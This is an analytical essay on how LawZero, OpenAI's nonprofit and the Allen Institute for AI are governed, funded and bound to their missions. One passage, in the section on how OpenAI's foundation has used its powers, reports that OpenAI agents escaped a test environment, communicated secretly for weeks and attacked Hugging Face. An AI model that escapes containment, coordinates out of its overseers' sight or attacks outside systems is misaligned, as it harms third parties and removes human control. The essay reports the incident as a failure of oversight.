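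Funding from more governments would be closest to what Bengio proposed in 2023. If ten other democracies supplied the US$2 billion in equal parts, each would provide at most about 9% of the total, and LawZero could afford to refuse any one of them. Arranging this would take a lot of negotiation. Nearly seven months passed between Ottawa's letter of intent and the joint commitment with Berlin, and Bengio writes in the same letter that time is one of the things LawZero lacks.

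## Who governs LawZero, and what binds it to its mission?

LawZero's board of directors is responsible for refusing requests from funders that LawZero ought not to grant. LawZero (2026) announced the board on 15 January 2026. Its chair is Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. The other directors are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, the chief executive of Mila; Sir John Rose, who used to run the engine-maker Rolls-Royce; and Bengio.

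LawZero also has a Global Advisory Council, whose members are unpaid volunteers. Its first member was Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, joined in March (LawZero, *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*, 2026).

The board may have shrunk since then. In June 2026 LawZero's *Team* page listed three directors besides the chair and Bengio, one fewer than in March. LawZero doesn't seem to have announced a departure, so the page may just be incomplete.

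### What the board decides and what the council advises

In both announcements, LawZero writes that the board and the council will together provide strategic oversight and safeguard the mission, without distinguishing their roles. Their priorities for the first year were fundraising, computing strategy and international growth. The people who must sometimes turn money down are therefore also responsible for raising it. That is normal for a nonprofit board, but few boards get most of their money from two governments.

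The directors of a Canadian corporation manage it or supervise the people who do. They can approve or reject a budget, a computing contract or a licence to use Scientist AI. They can also dismiss executives, including Bengio and his co-president, Sam Ramadori, who was not among the directors LawZero announced. An advisory council, by contrast, has only the powers that the corporation's rules give it, and LawZero has not announced any such powers. Council members are listed as "governors" on the team page, but that title doesn't give them a vote.

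The council could still put pressure on a board that departed from the mission. If the two former prime ministers on the council resigned in protest, they would embarrass LawZero in front of the governments that fund it. They could do this only once, and they would need to learn of the board's decision in time.

### How independent are the directors?

LawZero's board is independent by the usual measures. Five of the six directors don't work for LawZero, and none of them represents a funder that LawZero has named. LawZero also hasn't announced a seat for Canada or Germany.

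Unlike the other directors, Bengio helps supervise his own work, because he is also LawZero's founder and co-president. The others could outvote him or legally dismiss him, but many of LawZero's funders and researchers came because of him, which could make dismissing him difficult in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days.

His influence probably protects the mission for now, since he seems less likely than almost anyone to turn Scientist AI into a commercial agent. That protection ends when he leaves. His influence could also do harm while he is there if the design doesn't work, because he would be both the person best placed to tell the board and the one most invested in the design.

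Judging by the biographies LawZero published, Bengio is the only AI researcher on the board. A lawyer or historian could mistake the worst kind of mission drift, training the predictor on the results of its answers, for a routine upgrade, so the directors would need a second technical opinion. The team page lists outsiders who could give one, such as the head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Their opinion would be much more useful if the board could show them the training records.

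LawZero's ties to Mila go beyond Pisano's seat. Bengio is still Mila's scientific adviser. Justine Gauthier, LawZero's general counsel and board secretary, used to handle Mila's legal affairs and corporate governance, according to her official LawZero biography. Riehl reports that many of LawZero's researchers also have connections to Mila.

None of this is surprising in a project that began inside Mila. Mila is also a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who would gain from a deal that was bad for LawZero. But the two organisations could still compete for researchers or federal money, or disagree about what Mila's services are worth. LawZero doesn't seem to have published the terms of their partnership.

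Federal corporate law covers the most obvious conflicts of interest. A director who is also a director or officer of the other party to an important contract must disclose this and normally can't vote on the contract. Pisano would therefore have to abstain from voting on a contract with Mila, and so would Bengio if his position there gave him a material interest. That would leave four directors to decide. The rule covers only contracts and transactions, so it wouldn't stop Pisano from voting on, for example, whether to hire the next 50 researchers in Berlin or in Montréal, even though that decision might matter a good deal to Mila.

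Cuéllar has a different conflict of interest. Six days after LawZero named him, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. It builds the kind of agent that LawZero wants to guard, so it could become LawZero's customer, partner or competitor.

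The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so Cuéllar wouldn't profit from favouring it. But he would have responsibilities at both organisations if LawZero's directors discussed what to charge Anthropic for a guardrail, or whether to publish a flaw they had found in its models. The rule about contracts might not apply to him, because a trustee isn't obviously a director or officer of the company. It would still be sensible for him to leave the room for those discussions. On most other questions, his knowledge of how a leading AI company governs itself probably helps LawZero.

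### LawZero's legal form

The Government of Canada describes LawZero as a Canadian nonprofit corporation that dates from May 2025. That description fits a Montréal organisation incorporated under either the federal *Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act* (2009) or Québec's own law. In its announcements about its launch and board, LawZero doesn't name the statute, give the purposes stated in its founding documents, or say whether it is a registered charity.

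This kind of information is usually public. Corporations Canada, the federal registry, has a public database of federal nonprofits, but not provincial ones. According to Legalmondo's *How to Find Company Information in Canada*, a search there shows a corporation's governing law and directors, and the public can order copies of its articles. Québec runs its own free register, which lists officers and directors, according to the Government of Québec's *Find an Enterprise in the Enterprise Register*. The Canada Revenue Agency publishes a list of registered charities.

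The choice of statute probably matters less than what LawZero wrote in its documents. Under both Québec and federal law, members elect the directors, and changing the organization's purposes normally takes two-thirds of the members' votes, though the federal Act sets out the process in more detail.

### How a federal nonprofit changes its purposes

The founders file articles of incorporation, which must include a statement of purpose and any restrictions on the corporation's activities. Directors have to comply with the articles, but a broad purpose hardly limits them. LawZero describes itself as committed to research and technical solutions "that enable safe-by-design AI systems". If its articles use similar words, a later board could sell a commercial agent without amending them, as long as it could plausibly call the agent safe by design.

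A specific restriction in the articles, such as a ban on training models on the consequences of their answers, would bind the directors much more tightly. But research moves quickly, and a restriction that seems wise in 2026 might rule out a safer method in 2030. Enforcement would also be limited, because under federal law a contract that breaches the articles isn't invalid for that reason alone. A customer might therefore be able to keep something the articles barred LawZero from selling.

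Members have the final say over the articles. They are roughly like shareholders in a company, except that they have no claim on the profits. They elect directors at their annual meeting, according to a glossary from ISED, the federal department responsible for corporate law. They can also remove a director by a simple majority of the votes cast.

To change the purposes, a director or a voting member proposes an amendment, and the members receive its text with the notice of the meeting. The amendment passes by special resolution, which requires at least two-thirds of the votes cast. The corporation then files it with Corporations Canada, where officials check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements but don't judge whether the new purposes are better than the old ones.

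Directors must act honestly and in good faith in the corporation's best interests, with the care of a reasonably prudent person. These duties give the mission limited protection. Directors owe them to the corporation, not directly to donors or to people whom a misused predictor might harm. Canadian courts also tend to defer to directors who made a reasonable decision in good faith. If the members validly change the corporation's purposes, the directors must serve the new ones.

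Present and former members, directors and officers can ask a court to make the corporation follow its articles, or to let them sue on its behalf. Anyone else has to persuade the court that they are a proper person to bring the case. A researcher who saw LawZero start training on outcomes would therefore have no automatic right to sue unless they were a member or an officer. Funders can enforce their own agreements, but only on the terms they negotiated.

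The Act sets stricter rules for nonprofits that receive more than a small amount in public donations or government grants. If LawZero is a federal corporation, these rules almost certainly apply to it. It would need at least three directors, two of whom are not its officers or employees, and the announced board easily meets this standard. It would also have to file its annual financial statements with Corporations Canada.

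### Who are the members?

LawZero doesn't appear to have said who its members are, and everything above depends on who they are. Many Canadian nonprofits make their directors the only members. If LawZero did this, its directors can rewrite the mission that is supposed to bind them. If Mila were the only member, it could replace all six directors, which would give it far more influence than Pisano's seat does. Bengio could do the same if he were the only member.

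Suppose that the six directors are the members and each has one vote. If $n$ of them vote, a change of purposes needs at least $2n/3$ votes in favour. Abstentions and absences don't count, so the number falls when fewer people vote:

| Votes cast | Votes needed to change the purposes | Votes needed to block the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

If every member votes, four people can change LawZero's purposes and three can block a change. In the last row, two people are enough to change the purposes. This could happen if only four members attended, which is a quorum unless the by-laws set another number, and one abstained. It is unlikely, because the members would have seen the text beforehand and opponents would turn up.

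The two-thirds rule is meant to make it harder to change the purposes than to approve ordinary business. When all six board members vote, however, the rule makes no difference, because a simple majority also requires four votes.

Adding directors would protect LawZero's purposes less than it seems to. With seven members, changing the purposes takes five votes, but removing a director takes a simple majority of four. The by-laws could easily say that a director who leaves the board also stops being a member, if the two groups are meant to be the same. If so, four members could remove one opponent from the board and then change the purposes by four votes to two.

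Even a rule requiring unanimity could fail in this way. Under federal law, the articles can require more than a two-thirds vote to change the purposes, but no more than a simple majority to remove a director. So four of six directors could dismiss the two who objected and then vote unanimously. The dismissed directors could go to court, since former directors and members keep that right, and a judge might well find that the others had treated them unfairly. But they would already have lost their seats, and they would probably have to pay their own legal costs.

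A better protection is to have members who aren't directors and whose membership doesn't depend on the board. LawZero could give votes to the advisory council, for example, or to several universities and scientific academies in different countries. The directors would then need these members' approval to change the mission, and the members could remove directors who ignored it.

Outside members might be too busy to pay attention, or might elect directors who cared more about their own countries or institutions. They could also change the mission themselves if two-thirds of them agreed. But a funder that wanted to change the mission would have to win over two groups instead of one.

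### Which mission locks has LawZero published?

LawZero doesn't appear to have published any limits on what its directors may do, only general assurances about its nonprofit form and its board. Bengio told Goldman, for example, that the board should help keep the mission grounded in democratic values and human rights. Assurances like this describe how the directors should act but don't restrict them.

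Binding rules may still exist. When LawZero appointed Ramadori, well before it announced the board, it said it was putting a "governance strategy" into action. It then hired a law firm, Borden Ladner Gervais, and two consultancies to help with its governance structure and the choice of directors. Lawyers doing that work would normally have drafted or reviewed the articles and by-laws. The agreements with Canada and Germany could also contain restrictions. But if donors and future staff can't read the rules, they can't tell how strong those rules are or notice when somebody removes them.

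LawZero's *Website Privacy Notice* (2025) explains what would happen to visitors' personal data if LawZero sold its assets or merged with another organisation. Many organisations use nearly the same wording, so it isn't evidence that LawZero plans to do either.

If LawZero is or becomes a registered charity, the Canada Revenue Agency also supervises it. A charity's purposes must be exclusively charitable, and the agency can audit it and revoke its registration if it pursues other purposes. This would constrain a board that wanted to run LawZero as an ordinary business. It would do less to keep Scientist AI non-agentic, because the agency would check whether the work was charitable, not how LawZero had trained its model. Charities also face limits on running a business, which could make it harder for LawZero to sell products, as it hopes to do.

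LawZero could answer most of these questions by putting its articles and by-laws on its website. The articles would show how narrow its purposes are and whether changing them takes more than two-thirds of the votes. The by-laws of a federal nonprofit must set out the conditions for membership, so LawZero's would probably show whether anyone besides the directors has a vote.

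## What happened to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI?

OpenAI's founding documents have been on public file since 2015, but they did not prevent it from becoming a company that mostly belongs to investors and employees. The original nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and it still appoints the company's directors. But it owns less than a quarter of the company, and its mission must come before profit only in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit gave up the rest of its ownership and control in stages, mainly to raise money that donors would not provide.

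### From laboratory to company

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit. Its broad legal purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (Wiblin and Chan Loui, 2024), Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, goes through the documents and notes that OpenAI also told California it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders announced US$1 billion in pledges but had raised about US$130 million by 2019.

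In 2018 OpenAI published a charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI gave up nothing at the time by making this promise, and the promise was hard to enforce because it was in a statement of principles rather than the certificate of incorporation.

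In 2019 the directors decided that donations would never pay for the research, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit kept the power to manage the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Investors' returns were capped, and Chan Loui gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its investment. Any returns beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

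The nonprofit kept formal control, but it had moved nearly everything it needed into a subsidiary in which other people had a financial interest. Its employees moved to the subsidiary, according to Chan Loui, and could share in the profits. In 2022 the nonprofit had about US$19 million in assets. By October 2024 investors valued the subsidiary at US$157 billion, more than 8,000 times as much. Microsoft invested US$1 billion in 2019 and billions more later, and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing. But OpenAI kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence and reserved it for the nonprofit to govern.

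Creating the subsidiary was a reasonable decision. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui, argues that an OpenAI that relied on donations would have become irrelevant because it couldn't have paid to train leading models, and she agrees. She adds that nonprofits often own businesses. For example, a charity can run a spaghetti factory, pay tax on the profits and spend the rest on its work. But a charity usually owns all or most of such a business, while outsiders invested so much in OpenAI's subsidiary that they dwarfed the nonprofit.

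### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him, and the 2019 structure clearly gave them the right to do so. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four had lost their seats.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Investors considered suing the board. The directors could still have refused to take Altman back. OpenAI would have kept its name, models and contracts, but the directors couldn't make anyone work for a new chief executive, and Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If the staff had moved there, they would have kept trying to build AGI inside an ordinary company, with no nonprofit controlling it. So even a director who cared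 only about the mission had a good reason to take Altman back.

The documents gave the nonprofit formal control of OpenAI, including the right to dismiss Altman. It lacked control in practice because dismissing him would have driven away the people and money that made OpenAI worth controlling.

It's debatable how much of this came from the financial structure. Chan Loui thinks employees wanted Altman back because they all had an interest in the for-profit, and few people remained to stand up for the nonprofit. But many of them may simply have trusted Altman, and the directors never explained their decision adequately. The board might have won if it had made a clear public case and chosen a successor the staff respected. Stronger legal documents would have made little difference, though, since nobody had to go to court to defeat the board.

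### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a conversion, a legal change that moves a nonprofit's business or assets into a for-profit company. A public benefit corporation would run OpenAI, while the nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. The main reason was again to raise money. OpenAI expected AGI to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors don't want a board that can overrule them if it thinks the company is harming humanity.

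In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth about US$30 billion. The Markup (2025) reports that Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, had already estimated that control alone was worth at least that much. If he was right, OpenAI was offering the nonprofit nothing for its claim on profits above the caps.

Chan Loui doubted that any sum could replace control, because the nonprofit existed to guard against bad AI and could do that much better from inside the company than by making grants. But she thought its directors might reasonably sell if they could no longer force the company to follow the mission. Wiblin pointed out how desperate others were to get control and remove the cap, which suggests the nonprofit's rights were worth a lot. Both may be right, since investors might pay a great deal to remove even a small chance that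 a later, braver board would use its powers.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California then changed the outcome. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she began a review in October 2024, hired her own lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with California's Rob Bonta.

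In April 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes former OpenAI staff and nonprofit lawyers, gave the two officials a legal argument against giving up nonprofit control. Its *An Open Letter* pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. If so, needing money to build AGI is not enough to justify giving up control, because OpenAI could build it and still fail at its purpose. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent California a separate petition, and OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and plans.

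OpenAI had backed down before it sent that reply, announcing on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Delaware attributes this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain objected a week later that this control would be weaker than before. A public benefit corporation doesn't have to put its mission first unless its certificate of incorporation requires it. The attorneys general negotiated for several more months and secured such a requirement, but only for safety and security.

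### What the foundation controls now

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about US$130 billion. It also received a warrant, which is a right to further shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The recapitalisation also removed the profit caps.

The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares.

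The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety or security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. The company must also provide the staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

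But the foundation is not alone in being able to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can also do so by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Suppose that every share has one vote and the foundation votes to keep a director. With 26% of the votes against removal, the share of all other votes needed to remove the director is

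$$\frac{66.7\%}{100\% - 26\%} \approx 90\%.$$

That is a high bar, but it falls as the company issues new shares and dilutes the foundation's stake. The foundation now owns about 22.5%, which brings the figure down to 86%. If its stake fell to 10%, the figure would be 74%. Shareholders can't choose the replacements, so they would have to hope the foundation picked people they preferred.

Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. Since October 2025 it has required a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) cites court testimony about this by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor. The new threshold would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted against him. But with nine such directors,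 four could block a dismissal, and the foundation would have to replace some of them before the chief executive could be removed.

All but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. The foundation is supposed to supervise the company, so these directors supervise themselves. They owe their duty to the mission when acting for the foundation, but must weigh shareholders' interests when acting for the company. California requires annual training on the difference, which the company's compliance officer helps give.

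The foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares. Before it agrees to a change of control or a loss of its rights, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so the attorney general would probably have to go to court to block such a change. This is still much more scrutiny than Canada's federal registry gives a nonprofit that changes its purposes.

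### How the foundation has used its powers

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018 and accused its leaders of abandoning the founding agreement for profit. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, doubted that any court ever would, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*. The jury was only advisory, which Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) describes as a possible issue in any appeal. But Musk would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before an appeal could help him on whether OpenAI broke its promises.

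Kolter testified at the trial that the safety committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that it had delayed others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. This partly answers Weissman, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The two delays are evidence, but it's hard to say how strong without dates or reasons. A company loses little by delaying a release for a few weeks, so such a delay is a weaker test of control than the board's attempt in 2023 to remove OpenAI's chief executive.

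A harder test of the nonprofit's control came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026) gives a detailed chronology. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating with each other since May. In June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise its agents were responsible.

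OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it had the authority to intervene. But its members are part-time directors who can't stop a dangerous experiment if they don't hear about it, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The foundation could demand staff under the memorandum, but there is no public evidence that it has.

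In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the committee and the foundation's board (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). He is unlikely to be complacent, having written that rapid progress carried a substantial risk of catastrophic loss of control and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. The attorneys general had required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano would meet that condition if he has no seat on the company's board.

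In July OpenAI also added the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain note that both banks are OpenAI customers. The two directors have less reason than Christiano to slow the company down, though their banks' ties to OpenAI don't make them unfit.

OpenAI may soon have many more shareholders. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing but had not settled on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In December it was still private, and a listing in 2027 is possible. A listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares and spend the money. The Class N rights could survive a listing, since public companies often have special shares for their founders. But directors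 would know that public investors would see every delay reflected in the share price.

### Did the foundation get a good deal?

OpenAI's case rests on the foundation's control and its money. The foundation still appoints every director, its safety committee can halt a release, and the mission in its certificate hasn't changed. It began 2025 with about US$14 million on hand and ended the year with US$167 billion in assets, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That makes it the largest American charity by assets. If the nonprofit had refused all investment in 2019, it would probably now have neither this money nor any say over a leading AI company.

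Critics answer that the nonprofit's current rights should be compared with those it held until October 2025. Before that, it could direct the whole business, and the mission came first in every decision. Now the mission need not come first in decisions about lobbying, for instance, or how fast to expand. Governance of AGI is no longer reserved for the nonprofit. The company has adopted the charter, including the promise to stop competing and help a rival, but that promise is still not in its certificate of incorporation, so nobody could easily enforce it.

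The money is harder to judge than it looks. In 2023 Reuters reported that the nonprofit's direct stake was about 2%, but it was also entitled to everything above the profit caps. Let $V$ be all the profit that OpenAI ever distributes, and let $K$ be the amount at which every investor has reached the cap. Under the old terms, once $V$ is larger than $K$, the nonprofit receives about $0.02K + (V-K)$. Under the new terms it receives $0.26V$, leaving aside the warrant and any later dilution. The two are equal when

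$$0.26V = V - 0.98K, \quad\text{so}\quad V \approx 1.32K.$$

The foundation does better under the new terms below that point and worse above it. If $V$ were three times $K$, the foundation would have received about $2K$ under the old terms, but would receive $0.78K$ under the new ones. OpenAI hasn't published $K$, so outsiders can't tell how likely this is. But the founders of the subsidiary created the caps for the case in which AGI made enormous profits, and in that case the foundation has probably given up most of what it would have received. The warrant returns some of this, but it also gives the foundation a reason to want fast growth, which may conflict with caution about a release.

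The foundation's stake in OpenAI also doesn't pay for much yet. The foundation gave about US$41 million in grants in 2025. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least US$1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of the US$200 billion its stake was worth by September. Wiblin warned in 2024 that shares the nonprofit couldn't sell for years would help little if the important decisions about AI were made before then.

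On balance, the critics are right that the foundation gave up enforceable duties, but much of what it gave up was already hard to use. The nonprofit lost most of its practical control between 2019 and 2023, when its formal powers were strongest. The attorneys general could restore some of the formal powers that the 2024 plan would have abolished, but they couldn't give the foundation its own staff or company employees loyal to it. It would need both to win another dispute like the one in 2023.

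### How LawZero compares with the OpenAI of 2015

LawZero resembles OpenAI at its start, when OpenAI was also a nonprofit with a famous research team and no investors. When LawZero launched, PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* presented it as a contrast to OpenAI. LawZero does differ from OpenAI today, but the comparison with early OpenAI is more useful.

| | OpenAI in 2015 | LawZero in December 2026 |
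|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI that benefits the public | AI that is "safe-by-design" |
| Announced funding | US$1 billion, from private donors | About US$250 million, mostly from two governments |
| Investors or staff with shares | None | None |
| Large commercial product | None | None |
| Plans for openness | Open-source technology where applicable | Published theory; no commitment to release the model |
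| Public official who can defend the mission in court | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Unclear |

OpenAI and LawZero both also promised to be free of commercial pressure, but this promise doesn't stop directors from changing their minds when money runs short. Bengio expects Scientist AI to become more honest as it gets more computing power, so a LawZero board that agreed with him could sincerely argue that taking investors was the safest thing to do. OpenAI's board made a similar argument in 2019, when it said donations wouldn't be enough to achieve its purpose.

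If Canada and Germany pay in full, LawZero will have received nearly twice the US$130 million that OpenAI had raised by 2019, though training a leading model now costs far more. The two governments are unlikely to hire away LawZero's staff in a dispute, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's. But they can stop paying, so LawZero's board could still have a legal right that it can't afford to use.

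LawZero has also committed itself to a kind of AI that customers might find less useful, which OpenAI never did. That commitment makes drift easier to define. It may also make investors less interested, which protects LawZero for as long as it doesn't need their money.

If its board fails, LawZero is in a worse position than OpenAI's nonprofit was. OpenAI's critics could write to two attorneys general who had the power and staff to delay a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Their intervention saved the foundation's remaining powers. It isn't clear which Canadian official would do the same for LawZero.

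In 2015, OpenAI could have claimed most of the advantages that LawZero now has over it. OpenAI's staff had no shares to protect until the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could offer them part of the profits. LawZero could set up a company to sell guardrails without repeating this, as long as it owned the whole company and paid staff in salaries. Selling part of that company, or giving employees a share of its profits, would be much closer to what OpenAI did in 2019.

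## What do other philanthropic research institutes show?

OpenAI raised enough money to stay at the frontier of AI, but its nonprofit lost most of its practical control. Other institutes have taken donated or public money and remained independent nonprofits, but none has trained the most capable model of its day. The most useful comparison for LawZero is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which had one very rich donor and spent years building large language models.

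### The Allen Institute for AI

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014 to advance AI research for the common good. His company Vulcan funded it at first, and his estate took over after he died in 2018. According to a March 2026 GeekWire report, its main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a US$3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create.

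Ai2 kept growing for years after Allen's death. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, it spent US$44 million in 2021 and US$145 million in 2024, when contributions made up 99% of its income. Since 2023 Ai2 has filed the tax return for private foundations, probably because so much of its money comes from one source. American tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it gets enough support from the public.

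The Allen Institute for AI had small reserves for an institute with such a rich backer. At the end of 2024, its net assets would have covered about seven months of spending, up from two a year earlier. The board was also close to the funder. Its chair, Bill Hilf, had run Paul Allen's company Vulcan, and Allen's sister Jody had become a director by 2024. LawZero's board looks more independent.

Ai2's best-known product is Olmo, a family of language models. Many companies that call their models open publish only the weights, while Ai2 also releases the training data, the code and versions saved during training. In Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, two Olmo models share the top score of 89 out of 100 with Apertus, the Swiss public model. Outsiders can check how Olmo came to behave as it does, which customers could not do with a closed guardrail.

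Training such a model costs less than one might expect. The largest version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and took about 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. At US$2 per chip-hour, *Olmo 3* (2025) puts this at US$2.75 million. But most of the work happens outside the final training run. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the institute estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that holds for Olmo 3, the computing bill was about

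$$\frac{2.75}{1-0.82} \approx 15 \text{ million US dollars.}$$

This leaves out salaries. It also leaves out the 4.9 million hours of chip time that Ai2 used on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training data, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

Ai2 could not match the leading companies at that price. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo until 2026, describes the models in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* as far from the frontier, even compared with others of the same size. Publishing the weights doesn't explain the gap. As of 3 December 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, had much more money for training than Ai2 did.

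Ai2 came closest to the leaders when it started from another developer's model. In early 2025 its Tülu 3 405B rivalled models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on several benchmarks, Newsday reported. Ai2 made it by further training Llama, which Meta had already trained at far greater expense and released. LawZero's safety case doesn't cover a model made this way.

### Ai2's award and its losses

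In August 2025 Ai2 won US$152 million over five years to build open models for scientists. The US National Science Foundation is contributing US$75 million and NVIDIA US$77 million, according to NSF. NVIDIA says its support includes its own computers and software. Ai2 shares the award with four universities. The total averages about US$30 million a year, roughly a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. The American officials who announced the award spoke of both scientific discovery and their country's "global AI dominance", much as Canada and Germany combine safety with sovereignty in their support for LawZero.

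The award made Ai2 less dependent on Allen's money, but the institute still lost leaders. In March 2026 its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left to work on frontier AI. Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donations. GeekWire found that by May at least ten former staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team.

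Cost was probably only part of the reason. GeekWire's unnamed sources said that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing Ai2's general annual budget with funding for specific proposals, and that it would probably favour practical uses of AI over open general-purpose models. The fund replied that Ai2's work and mission were unchanged and that its strategy was still in development. If the sources are right, the fund's preferences mattered as much as cost. The computing for a model like Olmo 3 cost perhaps a tenth of Ai2's yearly budget, so Ai2 could have kept building models of that size if its main funder had wanted them.

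Ai2 has partly recovered since then. The computing cluster from the NSF and NVIDIA award came into use in May, GeekWire reported, and a member of the original Olmo team returned. In November Google gave Ai2 about US$5 million, plus US$1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small language models for studying how abilities develop during training. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest Olmo 3.

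Ai2's retreat to smaller models and applied science fits its stated purpose, which was broad and has not changed. Ai2 still publishes its methods, and no investor owns any of it. Small Olmo models are still useful to scientists who study language models. LawZero has less room to retreat, because a Scientist AI much weaker than the agents it checks might miss the actions it is meant to block.

### Two smaller laboratories

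Kyutai, a nonprofit laboratory in Paris, began in November 2023 with pledges of nearly €300 million. Its founders were the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, the shipping executive Rodolphe Saadé and Eric Schmidt, who later gave money to LawZero. Niel and Saadé each promised about €100 million, so no single donor pledged most of the money.

In July 2024 Kyutai demonstrated Moshi, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, which eight researchers had built in about six months. Few large companies had anything comparable in public use. Kyutai later published the weights. Moshi's underlying language model had only about seven billion parameters and could not match the best general models, but Moshi suggests that a nonprofit can lead in a specialised area for much less than frontier AI costs. Guardrails are probably not a specialised area, because judging whether any action by any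 agent is harmful takes very broad knowledge, so LawZero may not be able to do the same.

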